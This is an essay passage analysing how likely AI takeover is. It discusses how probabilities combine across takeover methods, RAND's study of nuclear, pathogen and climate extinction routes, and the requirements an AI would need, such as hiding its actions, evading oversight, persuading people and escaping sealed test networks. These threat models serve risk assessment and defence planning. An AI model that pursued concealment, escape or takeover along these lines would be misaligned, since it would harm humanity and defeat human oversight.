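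The 65 percent is the chance that a working method exists. To succeed, the AI also has to know which method works, or be able to keep trying until it finds one that does. If it has to choose blindly, and people would shut it down after one failed attempt, its chance of success is 10 percent. A superintelligence could presumably choose much better than chance, though perhaps not without experiments.

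The total is also sensitive to the estimate for each method. At 2 percent each instead of 10, ten methods give 18 percent. People tend to give a higher total estimate when they divide a possibility into named parts, as Tversky and Derek Koehler found in *Support Theory* (1994). One group of students estimated that 58 percent of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 percent. Someone who names ten ways for an AI to take over and gives each a modest-looking 10 percent may reach too high a total for the same reason. But listing methods can also correct for possibilities people had failed to imagine. In the experiment, the higher total was closer to the truth, since more than 90 percent of deaths were natural.

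The assumption of independence matters even more, because methods that look different may all depend on the same thing.

### When methods share a requirement

Suppose that all ten methods require the AI to work unnoticed for a year, that it has a 20 percent chance of managing this, and that each method then works half the time. Each method still has a 10 percent chance, exactly as before. The chance that at least one works is now

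**0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.20**

The total is 20 percent instead of 65. As with the designs for artificial blood cells, adding more methods of the same type can't raise it above 20.

The failure of one method is now also evidence about the others. Suppose there are 100 cases. In 80 of them the AI can't stay unnoticed, so the first method fails. In the other 20 it can, and the first method fails in 10. The first method therefore fails in 90 cases, and the AI can stay unnoticed in just 10 of those. If we learn only that the first method fails, the chance that any of the remaining nine works is about 11 percent. The rest of the calculation is in the table.

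| What we learn | Chance that another method works, if all are independent | Chance that another method works, if all share the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 65% | 20% |
| One method fails | 61% | 11% |
| Three methods fail | 52% | 3% |
| Five methods fail | 41% | Under 1% |
| The AI can't meet the requirement | Not applicable | 0% |

The reason for a failure matters too. If a method fails because of a problem specific to it, the failure is no evidence about the shared requirement, and the total stays at about 20 percent. Moriarty's group struggled to keep a probe in working order on diamond, which is mainly evidence against machines made of diamond. If the group had found that every new kind of molecular machine needs thousands of consecutive experiments, this would count against many methods at once, though not against bribery or hacking. A critic who wants to refute more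 than one story should therefore look for problems that many stories share.

The same applies to planning. If the methods are independent, completely blocking three of the ten reduces the danger from 65 percent to 52, and an AI that knew about the defences could concentrate on the other seven. If the methods share a requirement, halving the AI's chance of meeting it halves the total danger. It also halves the chance of success for any unlisted method with the same requirement. People may therefore be able to guard against a method they haven't thought of by removing something it needs.

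It is less clear that useful requirements of this kind exist. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) offers some candidates. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so some of these abilities may already be developing. Developers can't sensibly withhold all of them, because customers want AIs that can plan and carry out long tasks alone. Developers have more freedom to restrict an AI's access and to keep checking what it does.

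Yudkowsky thinks an AI would need much less. In *AGI Ruin* he says it would need only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", and suggests that for an AI much smarter than people, producing text that they read would probably be enough. If so, developers can't remove the one requirement common to every method without making the AI useless. A useless AI would be very safe, he notes, but building one wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. His claim depends on how much an AI could achieve through conversation. It might persuade a person to help, but it would still need computers to run on and time to act before anyone interfered, and people might be able to deny it those.

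Kraus looks for weak points in Sable's story in much the same way. He recommends tighter security, and he thinks researchers could take it more seriously when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't interpret. Each of these measures blocks only one part of one story, and Sable might find a way around it. But Kraus also complains that almost nobody in the story pays attention, which affects the whole plot. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. If every slow takeover depends on inattention like this, public alarm would make all of them harder. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from public alarm, because "humanity isn’t great at responding to shocks". Kraus answers that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own.

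### RAND's study of three methods

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, examines several takeover methods. It covers whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

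That standard is very demanding. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team studied three dangers that people commonly regard as existential threats. The conclusions below come from his article and passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

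| Method | Finding | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too dispersed, and there are too few weapons |
| Pathogens | Unclear how likely, but the team couldn't rule it out | Isolated communities would survive at first |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, though AI's role in it is unclear | It would have to hide industrial production on a vast scale |

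RAND's researchers called the climate scenario a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, so the study is less reassuring than a one-line summary would suggest. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for AI, but that it isn't absurd to say AI could do it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied on LessWrong with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these three methods. Vermeer's article mentions nanotechnology only as something other people believe in, and doesn't assess it. Three scenarios are too few to support a hypothesis about every scenario that anyone could describe. Ruling out nuclear war removes one term from the sum over methods but doesn't change the terms for unlisted methods.

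The RAND researchers also note that a capable enemy might combine several of the three methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Two methods that each fall short of extinction might cause it together, so judging each method separately may underestimate the danger from all three.

The study's list of what an AI would need is more useful than its verdicts on particular methods. RAND's researchers concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail unless the AI had all four of the following:

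- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The methods RAND studied share these requirements, but each requirement might not apply to some other method. An AI might not need to aim at extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one with molecular machines could kill everyone incidentally while using up the Earth's resources. An AI that already ran large numbers of robots might not need to persuade anybody. And an AI would need to survive without people only if it got rid of them. If it just took control, it could keep them working at power stations and chip factories.

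The Existential Risk Observatory's other main objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they need only break people's will or ability to resist. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's population of 9 million. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace it chose.

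The distinction is sound, but the percentage is misleading. The Dutch had been fighting an invading army for days and faced the destruction of more cities. German bombing killed about 0.09 percent of Britain's population in 1940 and 1941, roughly seven times the Dutch share, and Britain fought on. Whether people surrender depends on what they think will happen if they don't, so an AI would need to make a convincing threat, which might reveal its presence. We can therefore learn a lot from RAND's work about how hard it would be to kill everyone, but rather little about how hard it would be to take control, which is what most takeover stories claim an AI would do.

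Some of Vermeer's recommendations guard against particular methods. He would reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for new diseases. An AI could get around all of these measures by doing something else. They are still worth having, as he says, because people might use the same methods to destroy themselves without AI. The four requirements, particularly control over physical systems and the ability to act in secret, are a better guide to protecting against methods that RAND did not examine.

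### "It would find another way"

A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's reply asked why it didn't simply give a counterexample, a strategy outside RAND's three that an AI could use. If defenders of the takeover argument give an example and critics find a flaw in it, the defenders can answer that the AI would do something else. If they give no example, critics have nothing to examine. Either way, no refutation seems to count, and critics reasonably ask what the claim rules out. The Existential Risk Observatory concedes part of this, calling its own account of a takeover speculative and saying that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

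"It would find another way" is a fair answer to the refutation of one method if there are many independent methods, but confidence should still fall a little. Someone who began 65 percent confident that at least one of ten such methods would work should be at 41 percent after five have failed. Someone whose confidence never falls must think that the unlisted methods are almost certain to suffice. Their argument then depends entirely on that probability, which needs its own defence. If the methods keep failing for the same reason, confidence should fall much faster.

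A more substantial reply is that researchers can test the conclusion in parts. Physicists and chemists can check whether an example technology is possible. The number of experiments AIs need to develop new hardware is evidence about whether one could build that technology in time. Contests between AIs and people, especially those involving luck and hidden information, show how reliably greater ability leads to success. Researchers can also test the claim that an AI would use methods nobody had listed. A security team could block every route it can think of out of a sealed test network, ask an AI to get out, and record how often it escapes by another route. If successive AIs did this more and more often, there would be observations to support the claim that "it would find another way". If they all stopped at the same barrier, the team might have found something that every route requires.

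Proponents and critics disagree about how much such tests can show, because the tests can involve only AIs that people dare to test. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI that is safe to test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that some problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous. Critics may suspect that this lets proponents count alarming results and dismiss reassuring ones. Treating the two differently is partly justified. If a weak AI escapes, a stronger one with the same access presumably could too, but a weak AI's failure to escape doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. Still, a long series of failures by increasingly able AIs is better evidence than a single failure, and proponents who give it no weight make their claim much harder to test.

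The table lists evidence that should lower confidence that a misaligned superintelligence would win, along with relevant statements by Yudkowsky and Soares.

| Evidence | What it would weaken | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines prove impossible, or need decades of consecutive experiments | The nanotechnology example | They would give up the example but not the conclusion, which they say doesn't depend on it |
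| More capable AIs stop gaining on people in contests with luck and hidden information | The forecast that the AI would win | Yudkowsky accepts that limits on learning exist but thinks they are very high |
| AIs of increasing ability all fail to get past the same barrier | The claim that the AI would find another way | They doubt that AIs weak enough to test can tell us much about a superintelligence |
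| Competing AIs reliably expose each other's plots | The assumption that nobody could stop the AI | They expect the AIs to cooperate with each other and exclude people |
| Governments respond to early incidents with effective controls | Any method that depends on inattention | They doubt that people respond well to shocks |

Their answer in the first row is consistent, since Part II of their book describes a takeover without atomic manufacturing. But the evidence about nanotechnology, which takes up so much of the debate, then can't settle the question for them. If learning that nanotechnology wouldn't work wouldn't make them much less confident, learning that it would work shouldn't make them much more confident.

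The other rows describe results that people could observe before anyone builds a superintelligence. Proponents could answer the charge of untestability most directly by saying in advance which of these results would change their estimate, and by how much. Kokotajlo and Alexander took a similar risk by dating the events in *AI 2027*, and anyone can already compare its account of 2025 with what happened.
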